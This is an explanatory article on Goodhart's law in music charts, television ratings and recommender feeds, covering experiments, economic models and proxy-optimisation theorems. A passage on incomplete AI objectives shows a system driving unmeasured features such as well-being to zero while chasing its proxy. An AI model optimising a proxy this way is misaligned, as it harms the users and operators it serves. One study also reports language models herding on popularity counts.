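# Goodhart's law in markets and media: when sales, plays and clicks stop tracking what people value

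## What sales, plays and clicks are meant to measure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 to describe a problem with monetary policy, and people have since applied it to school tests, scientific publishing and machine learning. It is also relevant to music, television, news and online video. A record label or video site cannot observe what a song or clip is worth to the person who hears or watches it. Media businesses therefore base decisions on things they can count, such as sales, viewers, plays, clicks and hours watched. Using the counts this way can make them less reliable measures of what people value.

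Recommender systems, which choose and order what each user sees, have long treated a click as a sign of interest. According to *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024), a click often reflects doubt or even dissatisfaction instead. Someone who is unsure about an item may open it to find out, put up with it for a while and leave feeling that the time was wasted. The log still records a click and perhaps a minute of viewing. If a feed fills up with items like this, total clicks rise while users grow less satisfied, and their frustration eventually makes them less likely to come back.

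Clicks are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. The goal here is the value of a work or service to the people who use it. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a system selects for, or rewards, higher values of the proxy. It is weak at a site that prints a weekly table of clicks for its staff, and strong at a site whose software reorders every feed to get more clicks. Proxy failure occurs when pursuing the proxy makes it diverge, partly or wholly, from the goal.

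### Three wordings of the law

In the early 1970s central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by aiming at some measure of the money supply. Each bank naturally picked the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. A first-person account by Goodhart, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), adds the detail that matters: the oil shock and other upheavals would explain some loosening everywhere, but the breakdowns seemed worst in the very measures that banks had chosen as targets. (A measure with the best past record has probably also had some luck, so a little decline was due anyway.)

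At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart drew a general conclusion. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) restates it as the claim that a pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" when people lean on it as a means of control. He did not expect it to become widely known. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said that people know him better for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for his academic articles.

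The best-known wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’*, about audit in British universities, reworked a line of Keith Hoskin's into "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The American psychologist Donald Campbell developed his own version, which arguably came before Goodhart's, as *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out. Campbell held that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that people use it to monitor.

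These three claims differ slightly. Goodhart's is about a correlation, and it can come true without anyone cheating. Strathern's covers any measure with a target attached and doesn't allow for degrees. Campbell's is a matter of degree, with corruption as the cause, and it alone includes damage to the activity as well as to the measurement. Applied to a record chart, Goodhart's version implies that chart position will become a worse guide to which records people love. Campbell's also implies that the records will change, because people will start making them for the chart. Strathern's wording, taken literally, is too strong for most of media, because a chart under pressure can become a worse guide and still be much better than no guide.

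### Regulator, goal, agent, proxy

Economists, biologists and computer scientists have each described versions of this problem under different names. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that one mechanism underlies them all, with four parts: a regulator, a goal, agents and a proxy. The rats lived in Hanoi, where French colonial officials in 1902 paid a bounty for each rat tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats began to appear around the city, and some people bred rats for the money. The colonial government was the regulator, which pursues a goal by giving feedback, and its goal was fewer rats. The residents were the agents, which the feedback acts on, and the number of tails was the proxy.

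John and colleagues fill in the roles for social media themselves, and the scheme extends easily to older media.

| | Record chart | Television network | Video platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Shops, broadcasters and labels that stock, play and promote records by chart position | Schedulers who renew or cancel programmes | The company, acting through its recommender system |
| Goal | Music that listeners value | Programmes that viewers value | Videos that viewers value |
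| Proxy | Sales and plays | Audience size | Clicks and time on the platform |
| Agents | Recordings, and the artists and labels behind them | Programmes and their producers | Videos and their makers |

For social media, John and colleagues deliberately list the content as the agent, rather than the people who make it. Gaming, which means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, can happen without anyone intending it, though the word usually suggests a schemer. Even if the people who made a platform's clips had never thought about its ranking formula, selection would still favor the clips that attract clicks for the wrong reasons.

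John and colleagues give three reasons for using a proxy instead of pursuing the goal directly, and all of them apply to media. First, nobody can directly observe what a million listeners value. Second, the future is hard to predict, so a measure that worked on last year's programmes may miss something about next year's. Third, a regulator has to choose between options. A network with one free slot on Thursday evening must rank the candidates, and a consistent ranking implies a single score, even if that score combines many kinds of information.

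John and colleagues' central claim is that an imperfect proxy creates pressure towards divergence from the goal whenever the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are ways to raise it that are partly independent of the goal. A good chorus, for example, raises both a record's sales and its listeners' pleasure, while a discount or a lurid sleeve raises only sales. The best qualities of an album that people grow to love over ten years barely affect this week's chart. Once labels are rewarded for chart position, they shift effort towards whatever raises sales most cheaply, and some of that effort is taken from the slow-growing album. John and colleagues suspect that the risk rises with the number of separate causal routes to the proxy, but they say this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

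Several things can keep a proxy useful even when agents have reason to inflate it. Some proxies have such a tight causal link to the goal that agents can hardly raise the proxy without also advancing the goal. A subscription that somebody renews for years probably comes closer to this than a click does. Sometimes all agents inflate the proxy together, so the numbers lose their old meaning but the ranking stays informative. A regulator may also tolerate some noise. Most importantly, regulators may themselves face selection, so that those who follow bad proxies lose out.

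This makes the claim rather hard to disprove, because if a count still tracks value well after decades of pressure, one can always say that some constraint was at work. So the framework is more useful for deciding where to look for a gap than for predicting how large it will be in a given chart or feed, which requires evidence from that chart or feed.

Whether a measure fails depends on whose goal it is meant to track. A commercial network sells its audience to advertisers, so audience size may be very close to its real goal, and a dull programme that keeps eight million people from switching off is a success. Audience size can still be a poor proxy for what the programme is worth to those eight million. In John and colleagues' terms, these levels are nested, and the proxy at one level is often the goal at the next level down. Here the owners' goal is profit, the network's is advertising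 revenue, and the producer's is viewers.

### Purchases as evidence of value

Economists have a good reason to trust sales. Under an approach called revealed preference, they infer what people want from what they choose, without having to ask them. If a listener could have bought a jazz album or a pop album at the same price and bought the jazz album, economists infer that she preferred it. If her choices are also consistent (she takes jazz over pop, pop over opera, and jazz over opera), they can assign each option a number, called its utility, so that she always picks the option with the higher number.

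Paying for something is stronger evidence of valuing it than choosing it for free. Somebody who pays £10 for an album presumably expected at least £10 worth of value from it, so total sales give a rough lower bound on the value that buyers expected. The value they got may differ, because people often pay before they have heard the whole album. The bound is much lower when the price is zero. A click on a free video shows only that the viewer expected it to be worth a few seconds, or was curious whether it would be.

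John and colleagues describe price and profit as proxies too. In the standard account, buyers look for the most utility per pound, sellers supply whoever pays most, and profit directs resources to wherever they raise welfare most efficiently. In theory, total consumption then tracks total welfare. On this view, a label that makes money has probably made something people wanted.

Competition acts as a check on the proxies used at every level of a business. John and colleagues give the example of a company whose sales department rewards staff for the number of telephone calls they make. The staff keep calls short, so they make more calls but fewer sales. If the damage is large enough, either the managers change the measure or the firm goes bankrupt. John and colleagues contrast this with an apocryphal Soviet factory that produced millions of flimsy nails when planners counted nails, and one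 gigantic nail when planners switched to weight. The factory did not depend on anyone wanting its nails. A newspaper that pays its writers per article is in a better position, because its readers can leave.

This is a strong reason to expect that a badly misleading count will not last forever in a competitive industry. Economists have tended to go further and treat the survival of a business practice as evidence that it works. But a new way to inflate a measure can flourish before competition has had time to eliminate it. Competition also removes only the measures that lose money, and a measure can make money while serving the audience poorly. Economists recognise the standard cases as market failures, for example when a sale harms third parties, and John and colleagues add advertising that changes what people want instead of informing them about what is on offer.

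### Four meanings of "what people value"

So far "value" has been doing a lot of work without much scrutiny. It can mean at least four things:

- what people choose;
- what they enjoy at the time;
- what they endorse on reflection, for instance the next morning;
- what is good for them, whether or not they agree.

People usually value what they choose, but not always. The research on addiction that John and colleagues review distinguishes "wanting" from "liking". The brain's dopamine system drives people towards things, and that drive can exceed the pleasure they get. Behavioural economists make a related distinction between revealed preferences and normative preferences, which are the person's actual goals.

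Counts of behaviour mainly record what people choose. To learn whether people enjoyed something or how they judged it later, a business generally has to ask them, and their answers are known as stated preferences. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025), which describes the news-recommendation research platform POPROX, explains that surveys can reach satisfied readers who leave few traces in the logs, and can cover slow effects such as whether a reader develops new interests. But very few of POPROX's unpaid users engaged with its weekly surveys. Satisfaction is also not one simple quantity. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023), a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, linked it to people's past viewing habits and to how much control they had over the interface. A survey score is therefore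 also a proxy, though perhaps one closer to what people value.

It matters what a platform takes engagement (recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent) to mean, even when the platform wants people to watch less. One short-video platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. In a large field experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) found that the campaign raised late-night engagement by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and that the effects persisted for weeks after it ended. According to Luo, the campaign exposed users to content for which they had a large untapped appetite, and the recommender system learned from their response and kept serving it.

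Whether engagement failed as a proxy depends on what value means. If value is what people choose, engagement did not fail, because the platform found a demand and met it. If value is enjoyment at the time, engagement may well have succeeded too, although longer viewing is weak evidence of pleasure. If value is what people endorse on reflection, the answer depends on what users would say in the morning, and the extra viewing is a failure if most of them would rather have slept. If value is what is good for people, lost sleep counts against the platform whatever users say. The usage figures are the same in every case, and by themselves they show only what people chose.

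Many economists would treat people's choices as the measure of what they value. The principle of consumer sovereignty holds that people are the judges of their own interests and that no outsider may overrule them. There are good reasons for this. An outsider knows less about a viewer's evening than the viewer does, and can easily mistake a dislike of soap operas for concern about the people who watch them. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy took the position about as far as it goes, arguing that even an addict's drug-taking reflects the addict's preferences. As John and colleagues note, this rules out failure by assumption. If no behaviour could ever count as a mistake, clicks match preferences by definition, and the match is no longer evidence that clicks work as a measure.

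The better reply to the sovereignty principle relies on people's own later judgements, not an outsider's. These can disagree with their choices, as when somebody watches until two in the morning and wishes at breakfast that she hadn't. A defender of choice can answer that regret is easy to express, that people like to present themselves as the sort who go to bed early, and that what she thinks at breakfast has no special authority over what she thought the night before. These are fair reasons not to take every survey at face value, but they don't make choice the only standard. She has done one thing and said another. Respect for her doesn't settle which of the two a platform should follow, and a platform that ranks by clicks has already chosen to follow what she did.

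### Four ways the link can break

Knowing which kind of value is at stake still leaves the question of how a count comes loose from it. Manheim and Garrabrant's answer is a classification of four types. In their basic model a regulator cannot see the goal G, sees a proxy M, and keeps only those states of the world in which M reaches some threshold. Their own illustrations come from wind speeds and school tests, but each type has a counterpart in media:

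- **Regressional**: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors, so the records at the top of a chart are partly there through luck.
- **Extremal**: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range can give way at the extremes, as when a viewer who likes cookery clips gets a feed with almost nothing else.
- **Causal**: the regulator's own intervention raises the proxy without the goal, as when a site notices that satisfied viewers watch for longer and turns on autoplay.
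- **Adversarial**: agents with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as when a label buys copies of its own single.

Some data support the cookery example. *CIRS* (2022) reports a field study of 7,176 users of a video platform, in which satisfaction with a recommended item fell as the system showed more similar items, and fell further as the gaps between them shortened. The study inferred satisfaction from the share of each video people watched and their time in the comments, so it too relies on behaviour as a proxy. Real cases often mix the types. For example, a label that buys its way into a chart adds to errors that luck had already caused.

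The adversarial type is the easiest of the four to work through in a model, and Hennessy and Goodhart do so. A statistician learns a prediction formula from data collected before anyone had manipulated it, then publishes the formula. People who want a high score then adjust whatever the formula measures. Suppose a video ranking gives weight β to some trait, and inflating the trait by an amount *a* costs a video maker *ca*²/2, where *c* sets how costly inflation is. The maker gains β*a* from the inflation, so the best choice is *a* = β/*c*. The score is then too high by β²/*c*. If the platform doubles the weight, it doubles the manipulation and quadruples the error.

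In this version everybody inflates by the same amount, so the videos stay in the same order and the platform can subtract the excess, although the effort spent on inflation is wasted. Hennessy and Goodhart contrast this with work by Frankel and Kartik, in which differences among the agents prevent a complete correction. That seems closer to real media markets. A large label can usually raise a play count more cheaply than a teenager recording in a bedroom, and to that extent a ranking by plays favors whoever can inflate them at the lowest cost.

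## Popularity charts: luck, counting rules and imitation

Even if no label could inflate its numbers, the top of a chart would overstate the value of the records on it, because luck helped to put them there. The model that Manheim and Garrabrant use for this regressional type of failure treats the count as value plus noise:

M = G + noise

Here G is how much listeners value a record. The noise, or luck, is everything else that affects its sales, such as a snowstorm on release day or a rival's album being delayed by a week.

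If value and noise both follow normal distributions, the size of the overstatement is easy to work out. Let value have mean μ and variance *v*. Let the noise be independent of value, with mean zero and variance *n*. The covariance of G and M is then *v*, because the noise contributes nothing to it, and the variance of M is *v* + *n*. For jointly normal variables, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line, and its slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. So the average value of records with a count of *m* is

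E[G | M = *m*] = μ + (*v* / (*v* + *n*)) × (*m* − μ)

If luck varies as much as value does, the fraction is one half, and a title three units above average on the count is, on average, 1.5 units above average in value. Symmetry gives the same answer. The three units are a surplus of value plus a surplus of luck, and because the two have identical distributions, each accounts for half of the total on average. If the variance of luck were a quarter of the variance of value, the same title would be, on average, 2.4 units above average in value.

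Average value still rises with the count, so someone who knows nothing else about two records should pick the one that sold more. But the size of the lead tends to exaggerate the difference in value. A label that pays for a second album because the first sold well will tend to be disappointed by its sales, even if the artist is as good as ever.

### When luck has the heavier tail

The reassurance depends on the normal distribution, which makes large surpluses of value or luck extremely rare. The best explanation for a very high count is then a moderate surplus of both. If luck has a heavier tail than value, so that extreme luck is much more common than extreme value, the better explanation is one enormous stroke of luck.

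For example, suppose value is still normal with a standard deviation of one, but luck follows a Cauchy distribution of scale one, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. A title three units above average on the count is about 0.7 units above average in expected value, while a title ten units above is only about 0.2 above. As the count grows further, expected value falls towards the average. A buyer would therefore do better, on average, with a moderately successful record than with the biggest hit of the decade. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme choice, but other heavy-tailed distributions of luck can have the same effect.

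Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, point out that blockbuster books, films and records sell orders of magnitude more than average titles, and that professionals are bad at spotting them in advance. Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book. MCA Records spent $2.2 million making and marketing the singer Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in its first three months.

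Skewed sales don't prove that luck is responsible, though. The economist Sherwin Rosen argued that because a wonderful album costs about the same as an ordinary one, everybody can buy the best, so a small advantage in value can produce a huge advantage in sales. On that account, the chart exaggerates differences in value but still ranks albums correctly. Also, if luck multiplies sales instead of adding to them, sales should be compared on a logarithmic scale, where the random variation may be quite ordinary. Sales figures from a single history can't settle the matter, because nobody can rerun the release of Harry Potter to see whether it would succeed again.

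### The same songs in parallel markets

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) used a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. A student radio DJ and the music editor of a teenage website recognised none of the bands. About 14% of the participants who answered a survey said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had made up. Visitors rated each song from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it for free.

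The site sent a fifth of its visitors, about 1,400 people, to an "independent" world, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the others at random among eight "influence" worlds of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and developed separately.

A song's share of downloads in the independent world served as the benchmark for its appeal. This is still a count of behaviour, but star ratings give it some support, since listeners more often downloaded songs with higher ratings (a correlation of 0.87).

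The researchers ran the experiment twice. In one version, the songs appeared in a grid, shuffled for each visitor. In the other, visitors to the influence worlds saw a single list ranked by downloads. The table gives Salganik and Watts's figures for the influence worlds. The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is zero when all songs have equal shares and approaches one when a single song takes everything.

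| | Shuffled grid | List in order of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Total participants, including the independent world | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Chance that a visitor played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient of the eight influence worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In both versions, every influence world was more unequal than the independent one, which had a Gini coefficient of just 0.19 in the list version. Rosen's theory cannot explain the extra inequality, since all the worlds had the same songs and the same kind of visitor.

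Outcomes also became harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. Unpredictability was higher between the influence worlds than between random halves of the independent world. It was also about 50% higher with the ordered list than with the grid, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

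Value is the same in every world, so the formula treats any difference between worlds as noise. Showing people the count therefore raised *n* and made a high count weaker evidence of value. Salganik and Watts call this a paradox because the download counts give each visitor real and often useful information, but the more that visitors act on it, the less information the final counts contain.

Visitors to Music Lab were easy to sway, since the median visitor played one song and downloaded nothing. Salganik and colleagues suspect that influence is much stronger in real markets, where advertising, reviews and conversations between friends add to it. They are probably right that it is stronger, but the experiment provides no estimate of how much stronger.

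### How long false popularity lasts

Salganik and Watts next tested the effect of false download counts in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), which had 12,207 participants. They let real counts build up, then reversed the chart in some worlds, so that the most popular song swapped its count and position with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real, but the very best songs recovered over time.

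van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, thinks recovery is the normal outcome. An inferior song can hold its lead only if each new visitor chooses it at least as often as earlier visitors did. Suppose 15% of people would choose song A over song B on their own, but by chance 95% of the early visitors chose A. If the next group splits the difference between its own taste and the crowd's, 55% of it will choose A. The running total falls to 75% if the groups are the same size, the following group sees a weaker signal, and A's lead keeps shrinking.

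The data from the upside-down charts fit this account. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the swap promoted the less appealing song, and in all 20 that song's advantage shrank afterwards. By the second half of the period after the swap, the song moved from first place to last had more downloads than its replacement, 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

Van de Rijt also compared early and late downloads in the original 16 influence worlds. In 15 of them, the late downloads agreed better with the independent world. Correction was nearly complete in the grid version, where the site shuffled the songs. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, and downloads with no social influence would have given 0.79. Correction was less complete in the list version, where the site sorted songs by popularity, as real charts do. There the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, against a benchmark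 of 0.75.

The recovery seems to happen because popularity influences what people try more than what they keep. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) separated the two decisions in the Music Lab data and found that other people's downloads affected which songs participants sampled, but made no material difference to whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. A bad song at the top therefore gets many listeners, but most of them don't download it. When Salganik and Watts repeated the ordered-list version with 2,930 older and more international participants, these people played about twice as many songs, and success seemed to become more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because good songs were less likely to go unheard.

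This is the best argument for trusting a published chart, but it has limits. Rank correlations ignore the size of the gaps between songs, so a chart can get the order roughly right while its top song keeps far more than its share. Van de Rijt also deliberately leaves out cases where unpopular items are hard to find, such as when shelf space is limited. If a record shop stocks only the top forty, its customers can't make the choices that would correct the chart.

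Correction also depends on who is choosing. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 13 AI language models, which chose among song titles and then read the lyrics. Showing the counts shifted the models' recommendations away from their independent choices. This shift was about nine times as large as the one in people's downloads in the grid version, and four times as large in the list version. The models were also less able than people to correct themselves, though the tasks differed too much for an exact comparison. More capable models herded less.

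The songs in Music Lab were finished before the experiment began, but working musicians can look at the chart before they write. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,008 people to pick a small black-and-white picture, alter it and add the result to a shared collection, aiming to make something later participants would pick. When people could see how often others had picked each picture, the collections became less diverse and people made more cautious changes. For most of the experiment, outside judges also found the pictures less attractive and creative. That gap closed near the end and may have reversed, possibly because cautious editing protects a picture that is already good.

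### Ranking by clicks and likes

On many online platforms, a post's popularity decides where the next visitor will find it. According to *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, such rankings are useful assuming that good items become popular early and then gain further from being visible. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model a platform where this goes wrong even though every user is sincere.

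People in the model want to learn an unknown quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with a private estimate and each article reports its own, with both kinds of estimate normally distributed around the true value. Before clicking, readers can see only which side an article is on. Most prefer articles on their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on articles higher up the page. After reading an article, people like or share it only if it is close to their own view, and people with extreme views are much more likely to do this than moderates.

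The platform adds 1 to an article's popularity for a click and a further η if the reader also likes or shares it. Then it sorts the list again for the next reader. Likes from extreme readers therefore lift extreme articles, the better position brings them more clicks, including clicks from moderates, and some of those clicks bring more likes. In the long run, the clicks on articles that report an estimate *y* are roughly proportional to

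(1 + η × μ(*y*)) × f(*y*)

where f(*y*) is how common such articles are and μ(*y*) is how many likes they would attract if position made no difference. When η is zero, clicks follow the supply of articles, which clusters around the truth. As η grows, clicks follow the likes, which favor articles on either side of it.

The main result is that raising η increases engagement, but also increases the average error in what people read and the distance between what the two sides read. In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average error from 2.4 to 3.6. The proof assumes that an article's expected rank is a linear function of its popularity, an assumption the simulations support.

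The result depends heavily on the assumption that extreme readers are more ready than moderates to press the button. If both groups are equally ready, the result reverses, and a higher η concentrates clicks near the truth, where most readers already are. Engagement still rises. Germano and colleagues cite Facebook data in which people who share political news cluster at the two extremes, while people who share sport and entertainment do not. The model is therefore a good reason to worry about popularity rankings for political articles, but much less of one for songs.

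The evidence on political effects is mixed. Facebook gave more weight to shares and reactions in 2018. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, Germano and colleagues find that people who got their political information online became more likely to report extreme views after the change. But randomised experiments before the 2020 American election changed what Facebook users saw without measurably changing their attitudes. Germano and colleagues answer that the experiments, which lasted three months, were too short, and that altering the feeds of a few users misses effects on everyone else. Both points are reasonable, but their own comparison of internet users with other people around 2018 could also pick up other changes from that time.

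### From shop reports to scanned sales

A chart can also go wrong earlier, by miscounting sales. Until 1991 the American trade magazine *Billboard* compiled its album chart from record shops' reports, which ranked the best-selling albums without giving the number of copies sold. The staff who wrote these reports often relied on impressions, which favoured the rock and pop albums they expected to sell. Labels also had an obvious reason to court these staff. With the chart dated 25 May 1991, the magazine switched to SoundScan, a service that collected sales data from barcode scanners at the till.

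Country, rap and heavy metal albums soon rose. In June the rap group N.W.A's second album entered at number two and reached number one the following week. In September *Ropin' the Wind* by Garth Brooks became the first country album to enter at number one. These genres already had many fans, but shop staff had been underestimating their sales, and the old reports probably gave too little weight to the discount stores where many country fans bought their music. High first-week positions also became much more common, because scanners recorded a rush of buyers immediately, while staff had tended to move a new album up their lists gradually.

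The old reports were consistently biased against country music. The effects of luck partly cancel out as a chart covers more shops and more weeks, but the effects of a shared prejudice do not. Scanning removed much of this bias, so the chart more closely matched what people bought, but it was no better at showing what they thought of an album after buying it.

### Reading a chart position

For someone choosing what to listen to, the order of an accurate chart deserves more trust than the size of the gaps between records, and large differences in position deserve more trust than small ones. Suppose value and luck are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. A record one unit ahead of another on the count is the more valued of the two about 69% of the time, and a record three units ahead about 93% of the time. The third and fourth records on a chart may be so close that choosing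 between them by rank is little better than tossing a coin. Salganik and Watts regard the balance of signal and noise in real markets as an open question, so nobody can attach exact odds to a real chart.

A chart also reflects the tastes of whoever did the buying. When Salganik and Watts compared the independent choices of their younger and older participants, the appeal of the 48 songs correlated at only 0.37 between the groups. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds with younger participants but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds with older participants.

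## Qualities the measure leaves out, and the case of television ratings

A count can mislead even without luck, error or cheating, because it covers only some of the things people value. Tuesday night's audience figure tells a network how many people watched a programme, but hardly anything about whether they will remember it in a month. If the network then spends its money on whatever raises the figure, it may spend less on the qualities that make a programme memorable.

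*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about a person who gives an AI system an incomplete description of what she wants. The mathematics applies just as well to a network that gives its producers an audience target.

### Why the omitted features fall to the floor

In the model, the state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each feature that people value. True value rises with every feature. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if its cost, which also rises with every feature, stays within a limit. Each feature has a minimum value. The proxy rises with every feature it covers, but it leaves out at least one.

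According to the theorem, if the process of raising the proxy settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state.

Suppose a network has pushed its audience figure as high as it can go, yet one omitted feature, say the historical accuracy of its dramas, is still above the floor. The network could cut the research budget slightly without changing the audience figure, which by assumption doesn't depend on accuracy. It could then spend the money saved on something that would raise the figure, such as a more explosive opening scene. But that means the figure wasn't as high as it could go. So at the true maximum the network has no research left to cut, even if nobody there dislikes accuracy.

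Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four scores, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers use the sum of revenue and engagement quality as the proxy. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no score can go below zero. True value is then 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, it may reach a point where all four scores are 5 and true value is at its maximum of 20. But the proxy is only 10 there and can still rise to about 14.1. The system therefore keeps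 going until diversity and well-being are both zero, and true value falls to about 14.1.

### Immediate pull and lasting worth

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works with a smaller example that has just two features. For television, call them immediate pull (*x*), which makes people tune in and stay, and lasting worth (*y*), which makes them glad later that they did. True value is *x* + *y*, neither feature can go below zero, and the cost limit is

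2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before, so spreading resources across both features is better than concentrating them on one. The best feasible state has about 3.32 units of each, for a true value of about 6.64.

Suppose a network starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6, and can measure only pull. It is using 16 of its 20 units of resources, so it has some slack. Say it first uses the slack to increase pull, then cuts lasting worth one unit at a time to free resources for more pull.

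| Lasting worth | Most pull the network can afford | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Viewers gain at first. If the network could tell when true value began to fall, it could stop there, which is one of the remedies Neth considers. But the pull score rises at every step in the table. The last step gives up one unit of lasting worth for 0.08 units of pull, and a network that measures only pull will still take that step.

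A network that starts at (2, 2) ends up in the same corner, but true value rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. So the theorem alone doesn't show that chasing a proxy does harm. If the programmes are poor enough at the start, pursuing only ratings can leave viewers better off, although this network would have done much better to stop at (4, 2), where true value is 6.

A second theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which harm is certain. It assumes compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or very bad. Under this condition, pursuing the proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that some feature the proxy omits can fall low enough.

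Neth has two objections. First, a lot depends on that proviso. The television example satisfies compactness, yet the network that starts at (2, 2) comes out ahead because lasting worth can't fall below zero. Second, compactness excludes every case with a limit on how bad things can get. This restriction is strange, and for television it seems plainly wrong, since a viewer can always switch off.

He proposes two replacements:

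- **Minimal Balance**: every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. Pursuing the proxy to the end then never gives the best result.
- **Actual Balance**: some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every feasible state that puts it at its floor is worse than today. Pursuing the proxy to the end then leaves people worse off than they started.

Minimal Balance holds in the example wherever the network starts. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no feasible state without lasting worth is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). Minimal Balance is about missing the best schedule, and Actual Balance is about losing the present one.

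Actual Balance seems likely to hold for most real broadcasters, since a schedule with no lasting worth would presumably be worse than what they show now. But Neth's results, like the original theorem, describe where the process ends and not how quickly it gets there, and no real network has pursued ratings to that point.

The theorem also requires the proxy to ignore a feature completely, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose that word of mouth makes the audience figure respond to lasting worth a quarter as strongly as to pull, so that the proxy is *x* + *y*/4. The network then does best by choosing *x* = 4 and *y* = 2, which gives a true value of 6, about 90% of the maximum. It still invests too little in lasting worth, but neither lasting worth nor the true value collapses. This is a good reason to doubt that ratings lead networks to drop every quality except pull.

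### Paying people for what the count covers

A network relies on employees to adjust these features, and how it pays them affects how they divide their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how much an employer should reward the measurable part of a job when other parts are hard to measure.

In their simplest case, the worker's tiredness depends only on her total hours. She also enjoys working up to a point, so she will put in a reasonable week for a flat salary and split it as her employer asks. A current affairs producer, for example, might split a 40-hour week between checking facts and making the programme gripping. The network can measure the effect of the second task through the audience figure, but it can't measure the first. If it adds a bonus based on audience size, an hour spent making the programme gripping earns her extra money and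 an equally tiring hour of checking doesn't, so she stops checking. If the programme is worthless without any checking, the network does best to offer no bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose attention to detail is hard to measure. The result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, whereas economists had usually explained weak incentives by saying that workers dislike having their pay depend on luck.

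The tasks needn't be such perfect substitutes. If the measure is perfectly reliable and the worker does some of both tasks, the best reward for an extra hour of the measured task is

*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ is what the extra hour is worth to the employer, *B*₂ is what an hour of the unmeasured task is worth, and *k* is how many hours the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each hour she adds to the measured one. Suppose an hour spent on grip is worth £100 to the network, an hour of checking is worth £160, and each extra hour of grip costs half an hour of checking. The network should then pay £20 for that hour, not £100. If the tasks help each other, *k* is negative and the reward should be more than £100. This could be true of a crime writer whose research supplies her best scenes. So the theory doesn't condemn audience bonuses in general. It says that their size should depend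 on what happens to the rest of the work.

A strong reward for immediate output also does less damage when the person being paid owns the lasting asset, because she then has her own reason to look after it. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this could help explain why a magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed salary. By the same reasoning, a network could more safely pay a producer by audience size if the producer kept the rights to repeats.

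The evidence they cite comes from outside the media. Fast-food franchisees, who own the returns from their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations.

### Quality for the customer who might leave

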